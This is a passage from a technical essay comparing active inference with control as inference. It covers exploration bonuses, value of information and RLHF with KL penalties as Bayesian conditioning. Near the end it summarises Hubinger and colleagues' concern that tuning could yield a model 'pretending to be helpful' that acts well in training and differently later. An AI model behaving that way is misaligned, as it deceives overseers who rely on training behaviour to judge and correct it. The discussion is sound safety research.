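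Putting value in the prior is not enough by itself, though, because the free energy of the future can do the same and still has no net reward for information. An objective also has to use the agent's belief either before or after the observation, so there are four possible combinations. The table shows their scores for guessing and asking, with the dynamics fixed and, in the likelihood row, the same preferences in every state:

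| | Belief before the observation | Belief after the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the likelihood | 1.79 and 2.04: guess | 2.16 and 2.73: guess |
| Value in the prior | 1.42 and 1.35: ask | 1.79 and 2.04: guess |

The assistant asks a question only under the combination of choices that defines expected free energy, G. An information-seeking objective needs two choices. Millidge and colleagues identify one, and the other is which belief to score.

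### The case where they agree

Millidge and colleagues construct a variant of active inference that encodes value in the likelihood. Its objective has an extrinsic value, a state divergence and an action divergence. If we set ln p~(o | s) equal to ln p(O = 1 | s, a), this objective is identical to that of control as inference.

Active inference with hidden states matches control as inference with visible ones because p~(o | s) has replaced the agent's description of how states produce observations. Millidge and colleagues say that the goals have "hijacked" the observations. The assistant needs p(o | s) to infer things about the user from a reply, so it cannot also use that factor to record that it wants a satisfied user. Control as inference avoids this problem because O is a separate variable, so p(o | s) can still describe the agent's senses.

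### KL control

The theories also come close when the agent sees the state directly. The observation is then the state itself, so there is no ambiguity, and the information gain is the entropy of the predicted states. G becomes

G(π) = KL( q(s | π) ‖ p~(s) )

This is KL control, which chooses the policy whose predicted states are closest to a target distribution. Millidge and colleagues note that the objective also matches that of state marginal matching, a reinforcement learning method.

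Control as inference doesn't reward the entropy of the states, so the two objectives can still disagree. An agent whose preference prior gives 0.7 to a good outcome and 0.3 to a bad one minimizes G by letting the bad one happen 30% of the time. Without the entropy of the states, that plan scores 0.61 and a guaranteed good outcome scores 0.36. Lower is better, so the agent guarantees the good outcome.

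This seems to conflict with Levine, who groups KL control with control as inference. The explanation is that KL control can have different targets. Suppose we build the target from a reward by multiplying p(s), the distribution of states without any control, by exp(r(s)) and rescaling. Then

KL( q(s | π) ‖ target ) = −E_q[ r(s) ] + KL( q(s | π) ‖ p(s) ) + constant

The agent now maximizes reward minus a penalty for changing what would have happened anyway, which is the structure of control as inference. If the designer instead writes down the target directly as a preference prior, minimizing the same divergence makes the agent reproduce the frequencies in that prior. The two cases share the same mathematics and differ in whether the designer started from a reward or from a desired distribution.

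### Two claims of equivalence

Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020) argue in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* that active inference is control as inference with hidden states and a cost defined on observations. They join the agent's past measurements and its desired future observations into one sequence, and infer the states and actions that best explain all of it. The observation model describes sensor noise for past steps and the cost for future steps, so a future observation far from the desired one counts as improbable. The total free energy is a sum over past steps, used to estimate the state, plus a sum over future steps, used to control it.

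This works neatly with a quadratic cost, which is the logarithm of a Gaussian distribution up to scale and a constant. A cost that tolerates little error is like a precise sensor. The algorithm uses expectation maximization to estimate the unknown scale that converts cost into noise. In a demonstration with linear dynamics and a two-dimensional state, the algorithm estimated the state for 50 steps under random actions, then switched to control and gave the same solution as a standard optimal controller.

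Imohiosen and colleagues consider the optimality variable unimportant, just a way to handle cost functions in general. The relation between likelihoods and rewards supports this view. But the version of active inference they recover does not reward gaining information. It treats each desired observation as if it had already arrived, so it does not average over what the agent might see, and the agent has nothing to learn from the observation. An assistant that worked this way would treat the user's satisfaction as already observed. Asking a question cannot satisfy the user in one step, so the assistant would always guess what the user wants.

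Their demonstration could not have shown the difference, because in a linear system with fixed Gaussian noise, an agent becomes equally certain about the state whatever it does. Every plan gains the same amount of information, so adding the information gain to the objective would not change which plan the agent chooses.

Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, make a narrower claim. They separate two ways of building goals into active inference. The most popular gives each plan a prior proportional to exp(−G). The other, which Schwöbel, Kiebel and Marković published in 2018, multiplies the predictive model directly by the preference prior:

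reference = p~(o′) p(o, o′, s, a)

where o is the past observation and o′ the future one. Control as inference would multiply the same model by p(O = 1 | o′). If we set p(O = 1 | o′) = p~(o′), the two expressions are identical, and the reward is ln p~(o′). This version of active inference is therefore a special case of control as inference.

It also inherits the optimism bias when its inference is exact. The Cambridge assistant's guess succeeds in this sense with probability 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.37, and its question with probability 0.13. It therefore guesses 74% of the time. After guessing, it is 95% sure that the user will be satisfied, although the true probability is 50%.

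The popular version does not reduce to control as inference, but Gottwald and Braun find that its G depends on the agent's belief, which raises the same problem of a changing model as epistemic priors do. They say that researchers mostly ignore this dependence, and in effect minimize one free energy for perception and another for action. In their grid-world simulations, including the dependence could lead to very different behaviour. They conclude that the combined process is not a single variational inference, although part of the theory's appeal is that one quantity explains both perception and action.

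### What a desired distribution asks for

Gottwald and Braun also question whether goals should be probability distributions. The most literal way to act on such a distribution is to draw a goal from it and then infer an action that would lead there, which is known as Jeffrey's rule. Suppose a courier's preference prior gives 0.70 to winning the lottery, 0.29 to a day's wages and 0.01 to nothing. Working always brings the wages, while spending the day on the lottery wins one time in a thousand and otherwise brings nothing. Under Jeffrey's rule, the courier chooses the lottery 71% of the time, because the rule ignores how hard the goal is to reach. Conditioning on O = 1 multiplies the desirability of each outcome by its probability, so the courier chooses the lottery only 4% of the time.

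According to Gottwald and Braun, early active inference resembled Jeffrey's rule because agents tried to match the desired distribution. Later versions add a penalty for observations that the state does not determine. The penalty can reverse an agent's choice even if its predicted outcomes stay the same.

For example, suppose two lamps each light up half the time, the first when the tenant is at home and the second at random. Whatever value the courier places on a lit lamp, expected reward and conditioning on success both rate the two lamps equally. G is lower for the first lamp by 0.69, because that lamp shows whether the tenant is at home. The lower G reflects an advantage only if the courier has a use for that information.

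### One scale of entropy corrections

In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten and colleagues put these objectives on one scale. They start with the free energy of a model multiplied by preference priors,

F = KL( q(o, s, a, θ) ‖ p(o, s, a, θ) p~(s) p~(o) )

and add entropy terms at every step. The agent minimizes the total, so an added entropy is a penalty and a subtracted one is a reward. (The table of types of inference from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues listed terms in a score to maximize, so the signs there are reversed.) With s′ for the next state and θ for unknown parameters, the scale is:

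| Objective | What it adds to F at each step |
|---|---|
| Marginal inference | nothing |
| Cross-entropy planning | H[q(a \| s)] |
| Risk-minimizing planning | H[q(a \| s)] − H[q(s′ \| s, a)] |
| Full planning with G | H[q(a \| s)] − H[q(s′ \| s, a)] + 2H[q(o \| s, θ)] − H[q(o \| s)] |

Marginal inference is plain conditioning. Nuijten and colleagues identify it with KL control when the task is to choose actions. Cross-entropy planning adds the planning correction, which makes the agent commit to a policy. Risk-minimizing planning also rewards varied transitions between states.

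The last row adds the observations. One copy of H[q(o | s, θ)] is the ambiguity. The other copy minus H[q(o | s)] is the negative of the novelty, which is how much more predictable observations would be if θ were known. Epistemic priors supply the three entropy terms other than the planning correction. Nuijten and colleagues prove that this rewriting is exact, so the priors' dependence on the belief now appears as ordinary entropy terms in the objective.

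The meaning of "active inference" has changed even within this line of work. Seven months before the 2026 paper, *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) presented a similar table without experiments. Its row for active inference includes the reward for varied transitions and the penalty for ambiguity. The row has no planning correction, and it lacks novelty because the paper builds on the 2025 epistemic priors. The 2026 paper describes both the planning correction and the epistemic terms as necessary for proper planning with G.

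It also describes cross-entropy planning as maximizing expected reward. This is true if the forecast uses the real dynamics, but F does not require that. F's penalty for assuming luck is the one at λ = 1, where the courier still always takes the shortcut if only the planning correction is applied.

### Three grid worlds

Nuijten and colleagues tested the scale on three small grids where the agent does not know the layout (the parameter θ). In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross ice with two hidden holes, and one move in ten slips. Its sensors are noisy, but a scan makes them almost perfect for the rest of the episode. In RockSample, the agent can leave at any time for a reward of 1, or first collect any of three rocks, each equally likely to be good (+2) or bad (−3). It can check a rock from a distance, with more accurate readings at closer range. In Wumpus World, it has to find gold while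 avoiding pits and a monster that it can sense only from neighbouring cells. A scan there improves only one reading.

They ran each method for 1,000 episodes per grid:

| | Frozen Lake (success) | RockSample (average reward) | Wumpus World (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimizing planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
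| Older method with epistemic priors | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full planning with G | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

The older method recomputes the epistemic priors between rounds of inference and leaves out the novelty prior. On Frozen Lake it did as well as full planning with G, because a scan there lowers the ambiguity of every later observation. In the other two grids, checking or scanning is valuable for what one reading reveals about the layout. Without the novelty prior, the older method did no better there than the planning correction alone.

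The planning correction had little effect. Its gain on Frozen Lake was within the margin of error, and on Wumpus World it raised success by about four points. Risk-minimizing planning did much better on Wumpus World, which Nuijten and colleagues attribute to random slips. But moves slip only 1% of the time in that environment, compared with 10% on Frozen Lake, where the same term did not help. Some other feature of Wumpus World, such as the agent's uncertainty about its own position, may matter more.

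The full method is also harder to run. Its entropy terms have opposite signs, so the algorithm must minimize over some quantities while maximizing over others. As a result, the usual convergence guarantees for this kind of inference do not apply. Nuijten and colleagues slowed the updates with a damping parameter they had to choose separately for each environment.

The RockSample result looks like the clearest evidence for the novelty term. The full method retrieved 98.7% of the good rocks, and its average reward of 4.01 is about what an agent would get if it knew the quality of every rock in advance. All the other planners went straight to the exit. However, every planner in the experiment held its beliefs about the layout fixed while planning and updated them only when a real reading arrived, so its plans did not include the possibility of learning something and changing course.

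This explains why the other agents never checked a rock. Collecting an unknown rock has an expected reward of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. In a plan with fixed beliefs, that expected reward is the same after a check, so checking appears useless. A reading taken at the rock itself is always correct, so an agent that could plan to collect the rock only after a good reading would expect 0.5 × 2 = 1 from each rock. It would check all three rocks and expect a total reward of 4, even without any credit for novelty.

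Nuijten and colleagues hold the beliefs fixed so they can score each step's novelty against the same starting point and add up the scores. As a result, a plan that checks the same rock twice gets full credit both times, although the second reading would tell the agent less than the first, or nothing if the agent took both readings at the rock itself.

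## Does an agent need a bonus for information to explore well?

The agents in RockSample needed a reward for information only because they could not plan for what a check would reveal. Agents can therefore explore for different reasons. If an agent's objective rewards action entropy, it sometimes picks an unfamiliar action by chance. If the objective includes a bonus such as epistemic value, the agent is rewarded for anything that reduces its uncertainty. If the agent plans for how its beliefs will change, it explores whenever what it might learn would improve its later decisions.

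### Looking ahead

Decision theorists measure the benefit of looking ahead as the value of information. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, takes the idea from a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard, who asked how much reward a decision maker would give up to have a clairvoyant resolve their uncertainty. Real observations are less reliable than clairvoyants, so the general definition compares the best decision after an observation with the best decision without it:

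Value of information = E_o[ max_a E[ r(s, a) | o ] ] − max_a E[ r(s, a) ]

In the first term, the agent can choose a different action for each observation. The value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the observation.

In the earlier example, the assistant has to send the Cambridge sales figures without knowing which of two offices the user means. Suppose its rewards are the log preferences for a satisfied and an unsatisfied user, and asking a question subtracts 0.5. Guessing at once has an expected reward of −1.79. If the assistant asks first, it will know which figures to send, and sending the right ones has an expected reward of 0.9 ln 0.70 + 0.1 ln 0.04 = −0.64. Subtracting 0.5 for the question gives −1.14, so the assistant asks. Asking has the higher expected reward, even without a bonus for information, because the assistant will send different figures depending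 on the reply.

The reply is worth about 1.14 before subtracting the penalty for asking, so asking is worthwhile whenever the penalty is smaller than that. This value is not proportional to the number of nats the reply carries. If the user's reply were unclear and pointed to the right office only four times in five, it would carry 28% as much information as a clear reply but have 60% of the value.

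### Information that changes no decision

Suppose the assistant could also ask for the user's month of birth. If all twelve months are equally likely, the reply carries ln 12, or 2.48 nats, compared with 0.69 for the reply about the office. Its value of information is zero, because the assistant would send the same figures whatever the month. A planner that looks ahead would give up no expected reward to ask.

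Expected free energy, G, rewards asking about the month if the month is part of the model's hidden state. If the preference prior gives every reply the same probability, G is lower by ln 12 − ln 2, or 1.79, for asking about the month than for asking about the office. The designer could correct this by making each month reply less probable in the preference prior. At one-sixth of the probability of an office reply, the two questions have the same G, although only the office question helps. The designer could also leave the month out of the model, so that the reply has no epistemic value. But either correction requires the designer to decide in advance which facts matter, whereas a planner that looks ahead works this out from the rewards.

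The assistant can learn the month only once. Suppose instead that the hidden state includes a coin that someone tosses again at every step. Watching the coin gives 0.69 nats of information every step, so an agent whose preference prior is proportional to exp(r) will give up as much as 0.69 units of reward per step to keep watching.

Wei explains this in terms of how reward depends on belief. In an ordinary problem with hidden states, the best achievable reward is a convex function of the agent's belief, so the agent does at least as well on average when its beliefs become more certain. Information gain is concave, so it can be large when the agent is uncertain, and it is zero when the agent is sure. The bonus therefore rewards the agent only while it still has something to learn, and Wei warns that the bonus can distract the agent from its task.

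### Uncertainty about the model itself

So far, the assistant has known how its actions lead to rewards. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, argue that control as inference goes wrong when an agent has to learn this. Their example has N actions with fixed rewards. The first action gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 or −2, which the agent considers equally likely. Each of the others gives slightly less than 1 (0.999 in the experiment). The agent plays many rounds and remembers what it learns.

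The agent learns the second action's reward by trying it once. If the reward is 2, the agent keeps choosing that action, and if it is −2, the agent goes back to the first action. Over ten rounds, compared with always choosing the first action, this policy gains 10 half the time and loses 3 half the time, for an average gain of 3.5. The policy explores without a bonus, and it is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it has the highest expected reward given the agent's beliefs and everything it could still learn.

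The usual version of control as inference replaces each unknown reward with its current average, which is 0 for the second action. It then chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(β × average reward), where β scales the rewards. With 100 actions and β = 1, the agent tries the second action about once in 270 rounds, and it gives 98.6% of the probability to the 98 actions that cannot be the best. With larger rewards, the agent tries the second action even less often, about once in two million rounds at β = 10.

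O'Donoghue and colleagues object that the "posterior" this method computes has no close relation to the probability that an action is optimal. Going by the agent's own beliefs, the first two actions each have a 50% chance of being the best and the rest have none. They compare algorithms by their regret, which is the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knew the true rewards from the start:

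| Method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal policy | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |
| K-learning | at most 2.2 |
| Soft Q-learning | grows with the number of actions |

The Bayes-optimal policy loses 3 half the time and nothing otherwise. In each round, Thompson sampling draws one possible world at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if that world were real, so here it tries the second action half the time until it knows which world is real. Soft Q-learning, a standard form of control as inference, has regret that grows in proportion to the number of actions. This is true even with the best choice of β, which makes the agent choose almost at random.

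### Optimism that experience corrects

K-learning is O'Donoghue and colleagues' repair. Instead of taking the exponential of the average, it takes the average of the exponential:

probability of choosing a ∝ E[ exp( β Q(a) ) ]

Here Q(a) is the true value of action a, and E is the average over the agent's beliefs about that value. With β = 1, the first action scores e, or 2.72, and the second scores 0.5e² + 0.5e⁻² = 3.76. In the example with 100 actions, K-learning with β = 10 tries the second action 99% of the time.

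The same mathematics explains why the courier gambled on a gate that is open one day in ten. The courier keeps losing because the gate stays random however often it is tried, whereas the unknown reward is fixed and one try reveals it. The optimism bias is therefore useful when the agent is uncertain about something it can learn, but it is a fault when applied to random outcomes.

K-learning keeps the two apart in longer tasks. It averages over next states in the ordinary way, like Levine's corrected method, and puts its optimism into a bonus that it adds to the expected reward:

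bonus = σ² β / (2n)

where n is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state and σ sets the size of its uncertainty. The novelty term in G also shrinks at roughly 1/(2n) as observations accumulate. So the repair to control as inference is itself a bonus, and it resembles the one in active inference. But K-learning's bonus reflects how wrong the agent might be about future reward, and novelty counts anything the agent could learn about its model's parameters.

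O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that K-learning will eventually take any action that has some chance of being optimal. They also tested it on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent drops one row at each step and moves left or right. The only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent has to move right every time to reach it. Each move right carries a small penalty. On a grid with 20 rows, an agent that moves at random finds the reward about once in a million episodes. Thompson sampling and K-learning performed well as the grid grew, both with tables of values and with small neural networks, but soft Q-learning did not. They add that algorithms based on control as inference can perform extremely well when exploration is not the main difficulty.

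### Sticking to one explanation

A good exploration strategy also has to be consistent from one step to the next. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) shows this with a chain of states. At each state, the agent can leave for a reward of zero or move on for a tiny negative reward. The last state gives a reward of either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the agent learns which by reaching it once.

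Only leaving immediately or going all the way can be optimal. The average reward at the end is zero, so soft Q-learning leaves or moves on with nearly equal probability at every state, and the expected number of episodes before it reaches the end doubles with every state added to the chain. Choosing each action with the probability that it is optimal in that state does no better. Moving on is optimal with probability one half at every state, so the agent chooses at random again at each one and almost always leaves partway, which is wrong in both possible worlds.

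Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore use the probability that the optimal policy would reach a state and take a given action there. The optimal policy moves on from the first state only if the last state gives a reward of +1, so an agent that has moved on continues to the end. It gets there in two episodes on average, as does Thompson sampling.

This probability is usually too hard to compute, so they approximate it with an algorithm called VAPOR, which chooses the policy that maximizes

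Σ v(s, a) × ( E[ r(s, a) ] + σ(s, a) √( −2 ln v(s, a) ) )

where v(s, a) is the probability that the policy visits that state and takes that action, and σ(s, a) measures how uncertain the agent is about its reward. The second part is a kind of entropy term, but σ scales it separately for each state and action. It disappears where the agent has nothing left to learn, whereas maximum entropy reinforcement learning rewards randomness for ever. VAPOR reaches the end of the chain in the first episode. Tarbouriech and colleagues also prove that its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step approaches zero.

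They tested a simplified version on 57 Atari video games, with five runs each. It matched a standard agent's best median score with about half as much play. When the standard agent had a fixed entropy bonus, matching its best median score took about two-thirds as much play. These results are better evidence for practical use than those on DeepSea, which was designed to make random exploration fail. However, the simplified version combines a bonus for uncertainty with an entropy term that depends on uncertainty, so the comparison does not show how much each contributes.

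### What a bonus can stand in for

An agent that looks ahead may not need a bonus, but looking ahead can take too much computation. With ten actions and two possible observations at each step, planning for every possibility over ten steps means considering about ten trillion sequences of actions and observations. O'Donoghue and colleagues add that direct approximations to the Bayes-optimal policy can fail very badly without enough computation. K-learning and VAPOR reduce the computation by using uncertainty as a substitute for this search.

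Wei asks how well epistemic value does the same job. He compares the Bayes-optimal planner with two that, like the RockSample planners, do not plan for what they will learn. One of these maximizes reward and the other adds epistemic value. He proves that the benefit of planning for updates, at any single step, is at most

R_max / (1 − γ) × √( 2 I(s; o) )

where R_max is the size of the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. An observation that carries no information therefore has no value. The reverse does not hold. With one decision left, the limit is about 3.5 for the question about the office, whose true value is 1.14, and about 6.5 for the question about the birth month, whose true value is zero.

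Wei's main theorem gives an upper bound on how much reward each of the two simpler planners loses compared with the Bayes-optimal one. The bound is lower for the planner with epistemic value, by an amount proportional to the expected information gain. From this, he concludes that expected free energy approximates the Bayes-optimal policy. But the planner with the lower bound could still lose more reward, so the theorem does not prove that the bonus helps.

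The assumptions are also strong. One is that the planner with the bonus is no further from optimal than the planner without it, measured by the average size of each planner's advantage function under the optimal policy. That is close to what the theorem is supposed to establish. Another is that every action provides at least 2 nats of information, as much as it takes to narrow more than seven equally likely possibilities down to one. The assistant's question about the office provides only 0.69 nats. Wei acknowledges that the assumptions are conservative, and adds that in many problems the uncertainty soon disappears and all three planners behave almost identically.

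The result also depends on the sharpness of the preference prior, β. Wei shows that making the prior proportional to exp(βr) is equivalent to maximizing

r + (1/β) × information gain

If the assistant can only compare fixed plans, asking and then sending one office's figures has an expected reward of −2.29, compared with −1.79 for guessing at once. The information bonus is therefore its only reason to ask, and the bonus makes up the difference of 0.5 only if β is below about 1.39. Sharper preferences (a higher β) prevent distraction, but above this threshold the assistant no longer asks.

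An agent that can already plan for its own updates doesn't need the bonus, which can make it choose worse actions. Suppose only two rounds remain in the problem with the unknown action. Trying that action earns an average of 0 now and 1.5 in the last round, while choosing the first action twice earns 2. The agent should not explore, but a bonus of 0.69/β makes it explore whenever β is below 1.39. Wei makes the same point about sophisticated inference, the recursive version of active inference, which would match the Bayes-optimal planner without its information gain term.

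Da Costa and colleagues prove that sophisticated inference maximizes reward over any finite number of steps. Their proof takes β to infinity, where the weight of information gain relative to reward falls to zero, so any useful exploration must come from looking ahead. The result also assumes that the agent knows the rewards and the transition probabilities and estimates the state exactly, so it does not cover the kind of ignorance in O'Donoghue and colleagues' example.

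### Is the bonus in active inference better than others?

Da Costa and colleagues still see an advantage in G, because directed exploration follows from the objective without an ad hoc bonus, and because an agent explores until it has reduced its uncertainty enough to pursue its goals. They also cite experiments in which people explore both randomly and deliberately, and simulations in which active inference matched or outperformed reinforcement learning, especially in environments that change.

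The claim that active inference avoids ad hoc bonuses is weaker than it seems, because choosing β sets the size of the bonus. An agent's uncertainty may also never become low enough for its goals to take over, as the coin example shows. However, G does specify the form of the bonus, and the theory gives a reason to apply it to hidden states as well as unknown parameters. A bonus based on visit counts would not reward the assistant for asking about the office, because its uncertainty is about this particular user and doesn't depend on how often it has asked before.

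Beren Millidge (2024), in *A Retrospective on Active Inference*, is much more sceptical. He began his doctorate hoping that active inference would overcome shortcomings in reinforcement learning, and he co-wrote two of the main papers on how the theories are related. When he scaled active inference up with neural networks, it performed much like deep reinforcement learning. He came to see the two as essentially the same apart from how they encode reward, so algorithms from one can be used in the other. Exploration was the one area where active inference was supposed to have an advantage, but he found no particular practical benefit over adding a bonus wherever an algorithm needs one.

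He values the theory's treatment of perception and action as one inference problem, and thinks its structured models of discrete environments work well in the right setting. He also thinks Bayesian methods could help with AI safety, since some feared failures come from an agent being too certain about its goals. But he thinks the evidence that the brain works as the theory describes is quite weak.

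The retrospective is one researcher's judgement, and Millidge says he knows the field closely only up to about 2021. Later grid-world experiments by Nuijten and colleagues show large gains from epistemic terms. They do not contradict him, because they compare planners that use these terms with planners that have no information reward or an incomplete one, not with planners that have a well-tuned bonus of another kind. According to *Deconstructing deep active inference*, how to formulate epistemic value for agents built from neural networks remains an open question.

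## What does it mean to condition a language model on preferences?

Agents in mazes and grid worlds usually start with no information about which actions are sensible. A language model has a much more useful action prior, because it has learned from human writing which tokens tend to follow others. Developers who tune a model on human preferences want to change what it writes without losing that knowledge.

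The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they will prefer. The developer then tunes the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that the KL penalty prevents distribution collapse. If the developer maximizes only the expected reward, the best tuned model puts all its probability on the reply with the highest reward. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues cite studies of translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which tuned models lost fluency and variety. They concede that someone who wants a translation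 may care only about the single best one, but a model that keeps a full distribution can also indicate how uncertain it is.

### The penalty turns tuning into a Bayesian update

With the penalty, the developer maximizes

E_q[ r(x) ] − β KL( q ‖ p )

where β is the amount of reward that justifies one nat of divergence from the original model. This is KL-regularized reinforcement learning. (This β does the job of the temperature α, so a larger β means gentler tuning. The β that sharpened the preference prior in the Cambridge example worked the other way round.)

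To find the best q, define a candidate

q*(x) = p(x) exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

where Z = Σ p(x) exp( r(x)/β ) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β ( ln q*(x) − ln p(x) + ln Z ). If we put this into the objective, the ln p terms cancel:

E_q[ r(x) ] − β KL( q ‖ p ) = β ln Z − β KL( q ‖ q* )

The first term on the right does not depend on q, and the second is never positive, so the objective is highest when q = q*.

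Suppose the original model answers a complaint with a helpful reply 20% of the time, a vague one 50% and a rude one 30%, and the rewards are 0, −1 and −3. With β = 1, the weights p(x) exp(r(x)/β) are 0.200, 0.184 and 0.015, which sum to 0.399. Dividing each weight by this total gives the tuned model's probabilities, which are 50% for helpful, 46% for vague and 4% for rude. With β = 0.5, they are 75%, 25% and 0.3%.

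The formula for q* is Bayes' rule. If rewards are zero or negative, we can define an optimality variable for the whole reply, with p(O = 1 | x) = exp(r(x)/β). Then Z is p(O = 1), the probability that a reply from the original model succeeds, and q*(x) is p(x | O = 1). Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the tuned model samples from the original model's distribution, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

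We could get the same distribution without tuning by drawing a reply from the original model, keeping it with probability exp(r(x)/β), and otherwise discarding it and drawing another. In the complaint example, this would keep 40% of replies, so each reply sent would take about 2.5 draws. Korbak and colleagues use this to separate the choice of distribution from the method of sampling from it. For example, a developer who wants no curse words can choose a target that gives zero probability to any reply containing one and leaves the others in their original proportions.

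Developers can also condition a model by putting a control token before each training passage to mark it as good or bad, then prompting the trained model with the token for good text. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) found that training a model this way from the start gave better alignment than the other objectives he tried.

Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for tuning. They point out that maximizing reward without the KL term leads to collapse, while methods that match a target distribution work well even when they are not equivalent to reinforcement learning, and they conclude that the KL term explains why tuning succeeds. This is good evidence that the KL term matters, but it doesn't show that the tuned model depends on how we describe the objective. As the derivation shows, maximizing reward with the KL term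 and matching the target distribution have the same optimum.

### When active inference gives the same answer

Suppose the model writes a single reply and the conversation ends. The model observes the whole text so far, so the state s and the observation are the same. The action a is the next token, which joins the text with probability one.

Since the dynamics are deterministic, there is no luck for the optimality variable to exploit. The exact posterior is also something the model can produce, one token at a time:

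q(a | s) = p(a | s) × p(O = 1 | s, a) / p(O = 1 | s)

This is the policy that Levine derives from backward messages, with the original language model as the action prior. A token becomes more probable if writing it raises the chance that the finished reply will succeed.

For active inference, treat each complete reply x as a plan. The plan determines the final text, so the ambiguity is zero and the risk is −ln p~(x). Writing the reply reveals nothing about a hidden state, and the model's weights stay fixed while it writes, so the epistemic value is zero too. If the preference prior p~(x) is proportional to exp(r(x)/β), then

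G(x) = −r(x)/β + constant

Using the original model as the policy prior, the standard rule for choosing plans gives

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp( −G(x) ) ∝ p(x) exp( r(x)/β )

This is q* again, so no one can tell from the replies alone which of the two theories better describes a model tuned in this way.

The match depends on where the original model enters the calculation. A developer might instead write a preference prior that describes good replies in the original model's own style, setting p~(x) equal to q*(x). If the original model is also the policy prior, it is counted twice. In the complaint example, this would strengthen the original model's tendency to be vague, so the tuned model would be vague 67% of the time and helpful only 29%.

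### What breaks the match

The text so far rarely contains everything that matters. In the Cambridge example, the user means one of two offices, and the model can find out which only by asking. Suppose the original model asks and guesses equally often, the reward is the log preference for the user's next message, and β is 1. KL-regularized reinforcement learning makes the model ask 44% of the time. Active inference with the same preferences makes it ask 52% of the time, because it adds a bonus for what the reply would reveal.

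The difference could shrink if raters judged whole conversations instead of single messages, because the reward for asking would then include the benefit of sending the right figures afterwards. But pooling ratings also hides differences in intent between people. Korbak and colleagues cite two well-known studies in which raters agreed with each other on 68% and 72% of comparisons. A reward model trained on pooled ratings gives a reply the same score no matter which of these people is asking.

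Conditioning and tuning give different results when a model uses tools, because the model does not write the tools' results. Suppose a model can answer from memory, for a reward of −1, or search first, for a reward of 0 if the search works and −4 if it fails. The search works half the time, the original model chooses each option equally often, and β is 1. Conditioning the whole text on success makes the model search 58% of the time and raises the probability that the search works from 50% to 98%. Tuning with the real search tool makes the model search only 27% of the time, because the tool still fails half the time. The tuned model therefore cannot reach q* for the whole text, and the best it can do is Levine's corrected policy, which holds the true dynamics fixed. Active inference would also credit the search for the information it reveals.

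When the model lacks a fact and nothing it does before the reply ends could reveal it, there is no information to gain and the two theories still agree. They differ once the model can look the fact up or ask someone. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, expect step-by-step reasoning to let a model solve problems it could not solve in a single pass. Yet the calculation above gives this reasoning zero epistemic value, since no observation arrives from outside. The formulas assume an agent that has already worked out everything its model implies, which a language model has not.

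### Tuned models as conditioned predictors

Hubinger and colleagues think that large language models are plausibly well described as predictors of the world. They compare the process that collects training text to a camera. To predict what the camera will show, the language model needs some model of the world the camera records. A prompt works like evidence that a certain text exists, and the language model infers what kind of world would have produced that text. We can therefore condition the model only on observations. For example, a prompt can establish that a web page announces a cure, but not that the cure works.

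Tuning a language model on ratings can condition it on things that are hard to write as a prompt, such as "some text that people find helpful". Hubinger and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does only this, which they call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. They consider it plausible but uncertain, because tuning might instead produce an agent that pursues high reward. This matters for safety because a developer can make a predictor safer by choosing a better condition, but an agent would pursue its own objective whatever the condition was.

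Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways the hypothesis that tuning conditions a predictive model could fail. First, a model that predicts people must already contain machinery for modelling how people pursue goals, and tuning might remove the rest of the predictive machinery and let this part choose the output directly. Second, the condition might be complicated. A prompt supplies the condition as input, but tuning has to store it in the weights, and a simple agent that works out what earns reward might take less space to store. Hubinger and colleagues suggest mixing ordinary text prediction into the tuning, or penalizing divergence from the original model, so that the model must remain capable of general prediction.

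At the level of replies, the hypothesis is almost impossible to refute. Take any tuned model q that produces only replies the original model could have produced, and define

r(x) = β ln( q(x) / p(x) ) + constant

Then q is exactly the posterior for this reward. Every such model is the original model conditioned on something, even if tuning has turned it into an agent. The hypothesis is substantial only if it also specifies the condition and predicts how the model will behave on new prompts.

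Hubinger and colleagues worry mainly about this kind of generalization. A reward for helpfulness could select the condition "this is a very helpful AI", but "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" fits the same ratings. The two conditions could lead to the same replies throughout training and very different ones later. Hubinger and colleagues recommend using the logarithm of a probability as the reward, such as a rater's estimate of the probability that a reply has some yes/no property. By the formula for q*, such a reward corresponds to a condition that a person can state in words, which makes it easier to know what the developer has asked for.

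### Tuned models as unusual active inference agents

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models already fit active inference in most respects. Like active inference agents, they have a generative model that learns by reducing prediction error. Training on text serves as perception, and replies are actions. Replies affect the world when people publish them, carry out the plans in them, connect the model to other software or pick up ideas from them. Some of these effects later appear in the next model's training text.

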